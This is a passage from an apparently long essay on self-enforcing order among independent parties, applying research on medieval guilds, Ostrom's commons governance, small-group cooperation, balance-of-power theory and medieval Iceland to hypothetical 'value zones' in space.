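Dessí and Ogilvie (2004) argue in *Social Capital and Collusion* that guilds were mainly a way for merchants and rulers to share monopoly profits. They reject the idea that guilds arose to restrain foreign rulers. A ruler who taxed local trade through collectors had to let them keep part of the money, because they knew more about local conditions than he did. He gained more by selling the merchants a monopoly in return for fixed payments, loans or military help. The merchants could then exclude competitors, at the expense of everyone else.

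Most guilds consisted of a single town's merchants and held privileges from their own ruler. The earliest guilds date from the tenth and eleventh centuries, but merchants did not begin to set up branches abroad until the twelfth. These branches often relied on force from home. When the ruler of Ceuta seized Genoese goods in 1231, the Genoese fleet attacked him. This history is good evidence that guilds were not first formed to protect merchants from foreign rulers. It is weaker evidence against Greif's account of what some guilds later did, because he accepts that towns often founded them for other purposes.

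Dessí and Ogilvie's evidence about rival guilds is more damaging. Most international trading centers had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, which competed with each other and sometimes fought. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Smugglers weakened the embargo of Bruges in 1358, and after it ended the Flemish rulers gave extensive privileges to merchants from Kampen and Nuremberg, the main embargo-breakers. Even a guild with perfect control over its members would have had no control over these outsiders. Dessí and Ogilvie grant that a partial embargo could hurt if the guild was large, particularly if it sold goods that had no close substitute.

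Greif objects that a cartel theory does not explain why powerful rulers welcomed guilds of foreigners. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that a ruler could use a foreign guild as a counterweight to a local one that had grown too strong. Greif also argues that a cartel would reduce trade, whereas trade grew after merchants gained security. Genoese trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before a treaty of 1161 and rose to 1,057 afterwards. But the treaty also lowered customs duties slightly, and Greif says the treaty held because Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies, so the example is weak evidence about guilds.

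The two accounts are partly compatible, since a guild that can expel members who break an embargo can also keep out competitors. Greif himself says that the Hansa, once it was secure, turned to crushing rival traders whether or not they were more efficient. Von der Fehr and Harbord expect guild members to want fewer merchants than the efficient number, because each then earns more. A league of weak zones that could restrain a powerful one might also use its strength against outsiders.

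### Towns that answered for their members' debts

Medieval towns also used collective punishment against each other to enforce private debts. Greif calls this the *community responsibility system* and describes it in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. If a merchant failed to pay a debt in another town, the creditor complained to his own town's court, which then asked the debtor's town to pay. If that town refused, the court could seize the goods of any merchant from there, even one who had nothing to do with the debt.

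Suppose Andy is about to retire and owes Earl 10. He will never trade again, so he has no future trade to lose by keeping the money. But his town will go on trading with Earl's indefinitely, and if 100 younger merchants each expect to make 1 a year from that trade, an embargo would cost them far more than 10 in total. Their court therefore pays Earl and recovers the money from Andy, with a fine to cover its costs. Protecting the town's trade is reason enough to do this, even if the court doesn't care about justice for foreigners.

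Greif proves that this is a subgame perfect equilibrium under two main conditions. The debtor's town must value its future trade and any goods the other town has seized more than the cost of settling the dispute. The creditor's town must gain more from continued trade than from seizing everything within its reach.

The groups that govern value zones would resemble these towns more than they resemble individual merchants, since each could enforce law at home but not abroad. The system therefore suggests a way for inhabitants of different zones to make contracts with each other. It requires each zone to have a reputation, but not each inhabitant.

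Many records show that towns held people liable for the debts of others from their home town. Of the 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence made before 1300, 33 mention or regulate this practice, as do 59 of the 139 surviving letters on economic matters that the mayor of London wrote between 1324 and 1333. Even university students asked for immunity, because courts were seizing their belongings for such debts.

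Courts sometimes disagreed honestly about whether a debt existed. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice told the Florentine court that the heirs of a Pisan viscount owed her money. Pisa denied it, and Florence allowed her to retaliate. According to Greif's theory, two towns could not drop such disputes even if both wanted to trade. If the debtor's town always paid, creditors could invent debts, and if the creditor's town never retaliated, debtors could deny real ones. Each side had to lose something by insisting on its version, so the towns interrupted trade for a limited period and then resumed it, whether or not anyone had paid in full. Florence had at least 36 disputes, seizures or interruptions of trade between 1280 and 1298, involving as many as 25 other cities.

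Greif argues that the system's success led to its decline, because people found it easier to lie about where they came from as trade and towns grew. At the English fair of St Ives in 1275, the court held merchants from Leicester liable for Thomas Coventry's debt. They swore that he had never belonged to their community, but he then appeared and said that he was from Leicester.

Towns also became more divided. Rich merchants could borrow on their own reputations and had goods abroad that foreign courts might seize for someone else's debt, so collective liability now harmed them more than it helped them. Rich merchants gained control of Florence in the later thirteenth century, and in 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and many other Italian cities agreed to abolish collective liability. Retaliation continued in Italy for centuries, but mostly over robbery and other abuses of property, which the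 rich still wanted protection from.

The system's replacement depended on whether the towns had a ruler above them. England abolished collective liability for debts in 1275. According to a statute of 1283, merchants had since become poorer because they had no quick way to recover what they had lent. Royal courts took decades to fill that gap. In Germany, no central ruler was strong enough to provide an alternative. Towns still held each other's merchants collectively responsible in the fifteenth century, and some creditors hired feudal lords with private armies to collect their debts. Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433.

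## Shared resources and polycentric governance

Merchants could punish a cheat by refusing to trade with him. Farmers who share a river cannot protect themselves this way, because a farmer who takes too much water leaves less for the others whether or not they deal with him. River water is a common-pool resource, and unclaimed stars would be too. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many farmers, herders and fishers have shared such resources for generations under rules they made and enforced themselves.

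### A pasture with too many cows

Suppose four herders share a pasture, and each cow earns its owner 40 minus the total number of cows on it. If each herder keeps 5 cows, each cow earns 20 and each herder earns 100, which gives the group its highest possible total. But if one herder, Andy, adds 3 cows while the others stay at 5, each cow earns 17. Andy's 8 cows bring him 136, and the others drop to 85 each. Every added cow lowers the earnings of all the cows on the pasture, but Andy bears that loss only for the cows he owns.

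The others face the same temptation. Once each of the four keeps 8 cows, none can gain by changing only their own number, and each earns 64 instead of 100. With n herders, the group earns 4n/(n + 1)² of its maximum, which is 64% for four herders, 40% for eight and 4% for a hundred.

The biologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that many policy analysts agreed with him that users could not solve it themselves and that an outside authority had to impose rules. Others wanted to turn the resource into private property. Dividing space into value zones would apply this second remedy to the stars, but would not help with anything the zones still had to share.

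*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes communities that relied on neither remedy, including Swiss and Japanese villages that shared mountain land and irrigators in Spain and the Philippines. Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they show that self-government is possible, but not that it usually works.

### The water court of Valencia

Eighty-four farmers who shared two canals near Valencia met at a monastery in May 1435 to write down how they would divide the water and whom they would fine. Some of the region's rules were already more than two centuries old. Rain there is scarce and unreliable, so a farmer who misses his water can lose his crop.

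When water is low, the farmers on a canal take turns in a fixed order. Each may keep his gate open for as long as his crops need, provided he wastes no water, and anyone who is not ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. The next farmer in line is therefore usually nearby and impatient to start. He can see whether the farmer ahead of him takes too long, and that farmer can see whether he starts early, so they monitor each other without any special effort.

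The farmers also pay guards to patrol the canals. The guards answer to an elected official, the syndic, who must farm land on the canal. For centuries the syndics of seven canals have met as a court on Thursday mornings outside Valencia's cathedral. They hear disputes in public, without lawyers, and decide immediately. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

The surviving books of fines come from Castellón, where farmers organized their irrigation in nearly the same way. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The accuser kept a third of the fine and the syndic received the remainder. About 42% of the offences were attempts to get extra water, and most of the others were careless acts such as flooding a road. The fines were a few pennies at most, and the officials probably took account of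 what the offender could afford. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year were fined only once that year.

Ostrom used these books to estimate how often farmers stole water. Castellón had about 1,000 households, and if each had about 25 chances to steal a year, the total was about 25,000. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8% of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only 3.2%. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how many thefts went unseen.

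The fines were surprisingly small for such a low rate of theft. In the model of Milgrom and colleagues, a fine deters only if it costs the cheater at least what he gained, and a farmer with a dying crop could gain far more than a few pennies by stealing. Ostrom argues that most farmers would obey the rules as long as they believed that others did too. Frequent small fines showed them that the guards were catching thieves. A thief also lost the respect of neighbours he would probably live beside for the rest of his life. A heavy fine might have been a stronger deterrent, but it could also have embittered a farmer who normally kept the rules.

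### A pumping race under Los Angeles

Los Angeles sits on underground basins of fresh water. In the first half of the twentieth century, landowners, cities and companies pumped water from several of them faster than rain replaced it. The law encouraged this, because users could establish a right to water only by continually taking it. Lawyers told their clients to pump what they needed and worry about defending it later. Any water a user left in the ground might go to a neighbour, just as any star a group left alone might go to a rival. Seawater began to enter wells near the coast and threatened to ruin whole basins.

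In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 or so users combined. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut, failed, and sued the others in 1937. Six years later a referee reported to the court that the users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, although the basin could supply only 21,900 without running down. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.)

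Nobody knew whose rights the court would put first. Ostrom illustrates the problem with round numbers. Suppose landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet and water suppliers 18,000, and they must cut their combined pumping to 22,000. If the court favours the suppliers, the landowners keep only 4,000. If it favours the landowners, the suppliers keep only 10,000. If everyone cuts by the same proportion, the landowners keep 8,800 and the suppliers 13,200, so each side does better than its worst case. The users agreed on proportional cuts. One company never signed, but the judge bound it to the agreement, and it lost its appeal.

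The West Basin, on the coast, had about 500 users. By 1952 they were pumping 90,000 acre-feet a year, and a referee recommended cutting this to 30,000. The users negotiated a milder cut, in a contract that would bind nobody until the holders of 80% of the rights had signed and the court had approved it. A user could therefore sign without the risk of cutting back alone. The inland city of Hawthorne refused to sign and pumped more than before. It saved at least $100,000, while the falling water level hurt nearby users. In 1961 a court ordered Hawthorne to cut back, and it complied after its appeals failed.

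A state agency called the watermaster monitors the users and reports every year how much each has pumped. The users pay two-thirds of its costs and can ask the court to replace it. It prefers to publish violations and leave any lawsuit to the other users. When the Moneta Water Company went over its limit for a couple of years, the watermaster spent several pages of its annual report on the company, which soon complied. Up to 1990 the original parties had kept to the limits without any formal penalty, though newcomers who pumped without buying rights ended up in court.

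Users of the neighbouring Central Basin learned from these experiences. They gathered most of the information and settled the general terms before they sued, and reached an interim agreement within ten months of going to court. Their case cost about $450,000, compared with about $3 million for the West Basin.

### Eight principles and what they require

The rules differed greatly from place to place, but Ostrom identified eight principles that the lasting systems shared. She called the list speculative and did not yet claim that any principle was necessary.

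1. The users and the limits of the resource are clear. A farmer who saves water can then expect it to benefit his own group, which can hold him to account and reward him. The group must be able to keep strangers out, or have someone who does this for it.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more. In a federation of nine irrigation associations in the Philippines, the three largest contributors supplied 48% of the labour and materials and received 55% of the water. Users are more willing to do their share if they get a fair return, but they need a common way to measure costs and benefits. Groups with very different values might not have one.
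3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them. They can replace a rule that proves hard to enforce or no longer suits the resource. This works only if they can meet and agree without too much trouble.
4. The monitors are users or answer to users. A guard who neglects his work can lose his job, and a farmer who keeps watch learns whether it is safe to go on obeying the rules. The watching has to be cheap. A farmer can easily see an open gate, but Earl cannot tell what Andy's computers are running.
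5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence and the number of repeats. An occasional offender has good reason to return to the rules, while a persistent one may face expulsion. This requires that the group know the offender's circumstances and that it can survive a first offence. When a drought made one offence much more dangerous in the Japanese village of Shiwa, all the men patrolled the dikes together every night.
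6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. If each household must send a worker to clean the canals, for example, someone has to decide whether a child counts. Otherwise households that send strong adults will feel cheated and start to send children too. Both sides must be able to reach the court or meeting and be willing to accept its answer.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules. If they do, a fisher who dislikes a local limit can ask officials to overturn it. This requires restraint from any government strong enough to interfere.
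8. In larger systems, small organizations belong to bigger ones. The small groups can watch their own members, and the bigger ones can handle shared works. The Philippine federation, for example, rebuilds a 100-metre dam of bamboo, sand and rock that the river destroys at least once a year. Members turned up for about 94% of their required workdays in 1980. The small groups must value the shared works enough to keep contributing.

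Ostrom argued that these principles together make it reasonable for users to obey the rules except in dire emergencies, as long as most others do too. This strategy is more forgiving than threatening to cheat forever after a single offence, which she never found in the field. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka secretly took more from the common land than the rules allowed. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathized and expected the hardship to pass. The villagers still limited what they took, and the commons survived.

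These users had some advantages that value zones might lack. They lived side by side and expected their children to inherit the land, so they cared about the future. They were also fairly similar in wealth, skills and ethnicity. Similar stakes make it easier to agree on fair rules, and the Californian users, whose stakes differed more, took years of negotiation and litigation to reach agreement.

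### Talk and fines in the laboratory

In the field cases, the effect of punishment is hard to separate from the effect of talking. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested the two separately in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, whose title alludes to Hobbes's remark about covenants. Participants received either 10 or 25 tokens in each round and played for real money. They could put each token into a safe investment that paid 5 cents or a shared one whose return fell as the group put more in, like the earnings of the cows on the pasture.

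In the basic version, participants could not talk and learned only the group's total investment. In another, they played ten rounds without talking, then met face to face before each later round and chose in private. In a third, they could see what each person had invested and pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. Standard theory predicts that neither change will help, because nobody has to keep a promise, and a person who pays for a fine bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

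Ostrom's 1998 paper summarizes the results of these experiments. The percentages measure how much of the possible gain the groups obtained from the shared investment.

| Version | Tokens per round | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% |
| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before each round | 10 | nearly 100% |
| Talk before each round | 25 | 62% |
| Fines alone | 25 | 39%, but fines and fees wiped out the gain |
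| One talk, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fines and fees |

Talking helped because participants used it to work out the best plan and promise to follow it. They also scolded those who broke their promises, without knowing who they were. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Participants broke their agreements in only 5% of decisions when they had 10 tokens, but in 13% when they had 25 tokens and more to gain by cheating.

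When participants could fine each other but not talk, they mostly punished the heaviest investors, but some took revenge on people they suspected of having fined them. The money they spent on punishment cancelled out their gains from better behaviour. Even when participants could talk, fines gave only a modest advantage. Groups that talked once and then used fines kept 69% of the maximum, compared with 62% for groups that talked before every round and had no fines.

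In another experiment, six groups of experienced participants could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. The four groups that adopted fines reached 93% of the maximum and broke their agreements 4% of the time, compared with 56% and 42% for the two that did not. This suggests that people use punishment better when they design it themselves. But there were only six groups, and the ones that agreed on fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

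These results count against Hobbes's claim that words alone cannot bind people, at least when the stakes are small. They are weaker evidence that people can punish each other without a sovereign, because the experimenters guaranteed that any punishment took effect. Nobody could refuse to pay a fine, falsify the records or take another person's money by force.

Later experiments have given mixed results on fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports that letting participants fine each other improved neither cooperation nor the yield, even when they could also talk, while talking worked well. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues studied 288 students. Some groups could at first fine but not talk, and they saw how people could abuse punishment. Groups that then received guidance on discussing whether and why to use fines learned to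 coordinate them and cooperated better. Groups without guidance kept their first misconceptions and often gave up on fines or used them crudely.

### How well the principles have held up

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. It also coded 77 individual cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. It split three of the principles into two parts each. The table gives the number of successes among cases with and without each principle or part.

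| Feature | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear group of users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
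| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| No government challenge to users' rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small organizations within bigger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle was more common among the successes, and the pattern was especially strong for monitors who answer to the users. This supports Ostrom's principles, particularly because the studies covered forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems in many countries. But many case studies lacked information on some of the principles, and the reviewers generally relied on the original researchers' judgments.

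The figures also cannot show that the principles caused the successes. Success may instead make it easier for a community to pay guards and hold meetings. One study that Cox and colleagues discuss found that Indian forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, and suggested that villagers had hired guards because their forests were already in trouble.

Critics have objected most often to the first principle. Herders in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones with vague edges and negotiate access as conditions change. Other critics argue that a close community may not need penalties. Villagers in one district of Zimbabwe preferred to spend time reaching a consensus about water rather than punish each other. These examples suggest that some groups can replace a formal rule with frequent negotiation, though this would be little help to groups that are rarely in contact.

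### More than fragmentation

Vincent Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance goes back to a 1961 article on American cities that he wrote with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. Reformers at the time wanted to merge each metropolitan area's local governments into one. The three replied that separate governments could work as a system through competition, contracts and shared ways of settling conflicts. Elinor Ostrom extended the idea to shared resources, and it was a central theme of the Nobel lecture she published in 2010.

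In a polycentric system, overarching institutions link the self-governing groups, as Bruns explains in *Practicing Polycentric Governance* (2018). Groups that govern themselves but ignore each other are fragmented. The Californian basins show why the links matter. Users in the West Basin solved their own commons problem by cutting their pumping, but users in the Central Basin continued to pump heavily, and some of the saved water began to flow underground into the Central Basin.

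The users of both basins responded by creating a joint district in 1959. It taxes pumping and uses the money to refill the basins. It has almost no staff, so the county operates the works and the watermaster monitors pumping. The district originally bought its water from a single large supplier, which raised its prices in 1966. When bargaining failed, the district turned to another agency for treated wastewater. By 1987 the wastewater cost about $8 an acre-foot, compared with $153 for water from the original supplier. The district could switch because no one agency controlled the whole system.

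Another of Ostrom's reasons for preferring many centres is that nobody can reliably predict how a new rule will work. Suppose each new rule has a one-in-five chance of failing. If a central government imposes the same rule on ten basins, there is a one-in-five chance that it fails everywhere. If the basins try ten different rules, and their chances of failure are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one fails is 89%. The advantage of many centres therefore depends on whether a basin can recover from a bad rule and copy a better one.

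Ostrom argued that larger organizations should overlap with local ones, because she did not think wholly separate communities could manage everything. The larger organizations would help the local ones resolve conflicts, gather scientific knowledge, check how well local systems perform and protect resources that extend beyond any single community.

### How much these communities owed to the state

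Every community in Ostrom's main cases lived under a government, so none of them directly shows that people can share a resource with no ruler above them. The Californian basins are the weakest evidence for that claim. The users wrote their own terms, but they knew a judge would impose a settlement if they failed to agree. The state supplied engineers, passed the law that allowed the joint district and paid a third of the watermaster's costs. In the West Basin, the holders of 18% of the rights never signed the final agreement, and the court bound them to it.

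The Valencian farmers relied much less on the state. Ostrom found that no outside authority took part in enforcing their rules day to day. But they lived in a part of Spain where the parliament had limited the king's power by the end of the thirteenth century, and she thinks this gave them more freedom than farmers had in Castile. Peris-Albentosa (2015) writes in *Las huertas valencianas* that the water users governed their canals in connection with other institutions. Farmers in Alicante, further south, had less control. The crown took over their dam in 1739 and kept it for a century.

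Governments have also destroyed systems that worked. Many developing countries nationalized their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal force, but the governments could not afford enough guards, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. A study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found that the ones farmers had built from mud, rock and sticks produced more than the concrete and iron ones that national agencies ran. Users may therefore mainly need governments not to interfere.

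If so, they might manage equally well with no government at all. The review by Cox and colleagues cannot settle this, because a community whose rules no government challenges may have either a tolerant government or none. Better evidence comes from places where governments have changed or done little. Valencia's irrigators kept some of their rules when Christian forces took the city from its Muslim rulers in 1238. A historian wrote in 1887 that the irrigation community of Murcia had continued through very different political regimes. These farmers evidently did not depend on any particular ruler. But the Spanish Civil War interrupted the Alicante farmers' control of their water, and they did not choose their own officials again until 1950. The dictatorship that followed the war may have been as much to blame as the war.

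Prisons are a harsher test of self-governance because inmates do not choose their neighbours and have little reason to trust them. *Covenants without the Sword?* compares prisons in countries including Brazil, Bolivia and England, and argues that inmates create their own institutions when the official ones are inadequate. The size and make-up of the prison population help to explain whether they rely on ostracism or on gangs. But this is not entirely order without a sovereign, since a gang that controls a prison is close to being one, and the state still builds the walls that keep inmates in and outsiders out.

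The evidence from weak governments therefore suggests that users sharing a resource can watch each other, settle quarrels and collect small fines without much help. It gives much less reason to expect that they can handle armed outsiders or powerful users who refuse to take part. The other West Basin users spent years trying to persuade Hawthorne and then got a court to stop it. Value zones that shared a resource with a group like Hawthorne would have to stop the group themselves or put up with how much it took.

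## Order among a small number of parties

### Larger shares and fewer suspects

The West Basin had about 500 users, so most of them stood to gain little by fighting Hawthorne alone. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups are better at providing things that benefit all their members, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Suppose a telescope for spotting approaching dangers costs 10 to build and is worth 30 in total to the zones it protects. If two equal zones share the benefit, each gains 15, so either would build the telescope even if the other paid nothing. If 100 equal zones share it, each gains only 0.3, so none would build it unless they agreed to split the cost.

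A large group can also provide a shared good if one member is big enough. A zone that received 20 of the 30 would build the telescope even if 99 small neighbours contributed nothing. Olson described this as a tendency of small members to exploit large ones.

Small groups also find restraint easier. On the shared pasture, four herders who act separately earn 64% of the maximum, but two would earn 89%.

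Cheats are also easier to identify in a small group. Suppose the members promise to limit what they take from a shared resource but can measure only what remains. If too much is missing, an honest member of a group of two knows who took it, while one in a group of 100 has 99 suspects. A bystander benefits less from the group being small. If Earl and Andy accuse each other and Cora is the only other member, she has no other witness to ask.

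In *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, Dixit (2003) found that self-enforcing honesty can cover a whole trading world only if that world is small enough. In his model, traders live around a circle and each meets two partners in turn. They mostly meet people nearby, and news of cheating mostly reaches people near the victim, but honest trade with distant partners is worth more. When the world exceeds a critical size, traders are honest only with partners within a certain distance, and that distance usually shrinks as the world grows.

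Dixit explains the reason in his lecture slides, *Economic Governance 2* (Dixit, 2007). At the critical size, a trader is only just willing to be honest with the person directly opposite him. If the circle grows, there are two people at that distance, one on each side, with newcomers in the gap between them. When the trader cheats one of the two, the other may never hear of it, so he loses less by cheating than before. He also risks losing valuable trade with the newcomers, but in Dixit's calculations this effect is the smaller of the two for plausible values.

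Suppose the chance of meeting someone at distance x falls as e⁻²ˣ and the gain from honest trade grows as eˣ, with a deal between immediate neighbours worth 1. If the farthest partner is at distance 1 and everyone is honest, the average meeting is worth 1.46. In an endless world where people are honest only with partners within distance 1, the average is 1.26. An enforcer who made everyone honest would raise that to 2, but if he cost 0.6 per trader, the net average would be 1.4, still slightly below that of the small world. Dixit finds that worlds of intermediate size do worst, because they are too large to govern themselves and too small to justify paying an enforcer.

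Dixit, however, measures size by distance, and his circle holds infinitely many traders whatever its size. Three groups in three remote galaxies would be a large world by his measure, even though there are only three of them.

### Fewer partners to lose

A party with few partners also has less to lose by cheating. Suppose each of N parties deals with every other party in every round, on the payoffs of the running game, and that a party that cheats anyone loses all N − 1 partners from the next round on. Cheating one partner gains it 1 now. The trade it loses is worth (N − 1)δ/(1 − δ) today, so it stays honest if

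δ ≥ 1/N.

To deter cheating, two parties need a discount factor (δ) of at least 1/2, three need 1/3, and 100 need 1/100. By this measure, a large community deters cheating far better than a small one.

But a party that expects to lose all its partners anyway would do better to cheat them all at once. It would gain N − 1 immediately and lose N − 1 in every later round, so the threshold is 1/2 however many parties there are. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) reaches the same conclusion about firms that compete in several markets. If the firms and markets are identical, a threat to retaliate in every market for cheating in any one supports no more collusion than separate threats would, because a firm that decides to cheat will cheat in all of them.

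The advantage of a larger group therefore depends on how many partners a party can cheat before the rest react. If it can cheat m of them, the threshold is m/(m + N − 1). In a group of 100, a party that can cheat ten partners at once needs a δ of about 0.09 to stay honest, which is still low. In a group of three, a party that can cheat two partners can cheat everyone else at once, and the threshold rises to 0.5.

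Joint punishment does help if the relationships differ. Suppose Earl deals with Andy every round but with Cora only every second round, and δ is 0.65. His future trade with Andy is worth 1.86, more than the 1 he could gain by cheating Andy. His future trade with Cora is worth only 0.73, so her threat to stop dealing with him would not be enough to keep him honest. If both stop dealing with him whenever he cheats either of them, he could gain 2 by cheating both but would lose 2.59, because his trade with Andy is worth enough to make up for the shortfall with Cora.

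This arrangement fails if Andy doesn't punish Earl for cheating Cora, and a small group has nobody to take Andy's place. In a group of three where a cheat can rob only one partner at a time, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if the third party keeps trading with the cheat. In a group of 100, one member who keeps trading with the cheat raises it only from 1/100 to 1/99. The third party in the small group also has a stronger motive to keep trading, since the cheat accounts for half its trade, compared with about 1% in the large group.

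The parties in a small group may also differ greatly in size. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* models two traders who each earn an amount equal to their own size from honest dealing and can gain more by cheating a larger partner. With the running payoffs, a trader of size 1 who faces a partner of size 4 gets 1 by being honest and 5 by cheating. He stays honest only if δ is at least 0.8, whereas his partner needs only 0.2. The paper concludes that if the inequality is too great, only a formal institution that can coerce cheats will keep both honest. But the larger trader could pay the smaller one 1.5 after every honest round. Each would then earn 2.5 from honesty and could get 5 by cheating, so a δ of 0.5 would be enough to keep both honest.

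### The balance of power

In the cases so far, a party that cheated lost only trade. States have also tried to restrain each other by combining their armies against any state that threatens the rest. *System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 2010) quotes Quincy Wright, who described the balance of power as a system that convinces every state that an aggressor would meet "an invincible combination of the others". If this system works, it is self-enforcing, because each state joins the combination to protect itself.

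Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, worked out when self-interested states would behave in this way. Suppose countries A, B and C have resources of 120, 100 and 80, and the side with more resources always wins. A and B could conquer C and divide its 80. But neither can let the other end up with more than 150, half the total, because a country with more than half could conquer everyone else. A would therefore have to take 30 and B 50, leaving each with 150.

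C can prevent this by giving 30 to A before the attack. A then has 150, the most it could have hoped to get from the war. C loses 30 instead of 80 and survives.

The new distribution of 150, 100 and 50 is stable. A holds exactly half of the total, so A cannot defeat B and C together, nor can they defeat A. B will not help A to attack C, because any further gain would give A more than half and leave B unable to defend itself. If B attacked C without A's help, A could attack B and end up with more than half.

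Niou and Ordeshook distinguish a system in which every country survives from one in which every country also keeps its resources. The original distribution is stable only in the first sense, since C survives by giving up more than a third of its resources. A value zone in C's position might stay independent but lose many of its galaxies.

Very small countries may not survive. Suppose four countries have resources of 110, 100, 80 and 10. The smallest cannot secure its safety by giving resources to the largest, which would need 40 more to reach half the total. Its 10 would also never turn a losing alliance into a winning one, so the others have no reason to protect it.

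The theory assumes that countries can divide their resources as finely as they like, transfer them without loss and turn them directly into strength. It also assumes that leaders anticipate the conflicts their actions might start and put survival before gain. A later version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990), compares this imagined world to the frictionless planes of physics. It concludes only that a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty in at least one such world.

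C's escape also requires that C complete the transfer before B can respond, as Wagner (1986) notes in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*. Otherwise B can offer to join C against A, with their combined 180 against A's 120, and both would prefer that to letting A reach half. C might then keep more of its resources, but it would have to rely on B rather than on a completed transfer.

Alliances become more dangerous if the stronger side does not always win. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three powerful people in an authoritarian state, two of whom may combine against the third even though they know they will fight each other afterwards. Suppose three parties have 100 units of resources each, and two of them have an 80% chance of defeating the third. The winners then fight for all 300 at even odds. Each ally has a 40% chance of ending up with everything, which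 is worth 120 on average, compared with 100 if it keeps the peace. A party that put survival first would refuse this gamble because it carries a 60% chance of destruction. A group of total utilitarians might accept it, because they value resources in proportion to their amount.

Defence dominance would make conquest harder even for an alliance. If attackers needed three times the defender's resources, A and B would need 240 to conquer C but would have only 220 between them.

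In Wagner's own model, systems of two to five states can be stable, and three is in one sense the most stable number. For each number of states, at least one distribution of power also leads to peace, and the more stable of these distributions are unequal.

Wagner's most surprising result is that states may be less secure if they can make binding agreements. C's main protection is that A and B cannot trust each other to divide C's resources as agreed. C would lose that protection if they could sign an unbreakable treaty to split it and then leave each other alone. He suggests that the US-Soviet quarrel over the division of Germany may be a real case of this distrust. The iron-clad contracts that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make possible could therefore help two zones destroy a third, unless all three had first signed a contract ruling this out.

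### Chieftains in medieval Iceland

Medieval Iceland had courts and shared laws but no king, police or army. From about 930, its chieftains met every summer at an assembly, the Althing, where courts decided disputes. The winner had to enforce the judgment himself, usually with his chieftain's help. If the loser refused to comply, the winner could have him declared an outlaw, and anyone could then legally kill him.

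After a reform in the 960s, Iceland had 39 chieftaincies. A farmer could choose which chieftain to follow, so a chieftain who failed to protect his followers could lose them to a rival. But a chieftaincy was private property, which its owner could sell, share or leave to his heirs, and one man could hold several. By the early thirteenth century, about half a dozen families controlled most of them. Some of these families ruled whole regions, where farmers no longer had a real choice of chieftain.

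These families fought for control of the island from about 1220. Several of their leaders became retainers of King Hákon of Norway, who used their rivalry to extend his influence. In 1258 he made one of them, Gissur Þorvaldsson, earl of Iceland. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders swore allegiance to the king and agreed to pay him tribute, and he promised them peace in return.

Iceland's system lasted for almost three centuries and collapsed after power had concentrated in a few families. The concentration may not have caused the collapse, because other things had changed at about the same time. Chieftains who owned churches had gained a steady income from tithes, which made them less dependent on their followers, and the Norwegian king had become strong enough to interfere. Iceland is better evidence that a system with many parties may end up with few. Its chieftains could combine to resist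 an attack, but they had no equally good defence against a rival who bought or inherited one chieftaincy after another.

The final decades may also have been less bloody than their reputation suggests. In *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), the economist David Friedman estimated that the fighting killed people at roughly the US murder rate at the time he wrote. Even so, many Icelanders evidently preferred a distant king to more fighting. The ocean had protected them from invasion, but the king gained the island largely through its own chieftains.

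### States that disappeared

Modern states provide more evidence about survival without a common ruler. In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) defines *state death* as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. A state can die peacefully, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany in 1990, or through conquest and occupation.

From 1816 to 1945, about 43 states disappeared, an average of one every three years, when the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period ended violently. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of Fazal's book *State Death*.

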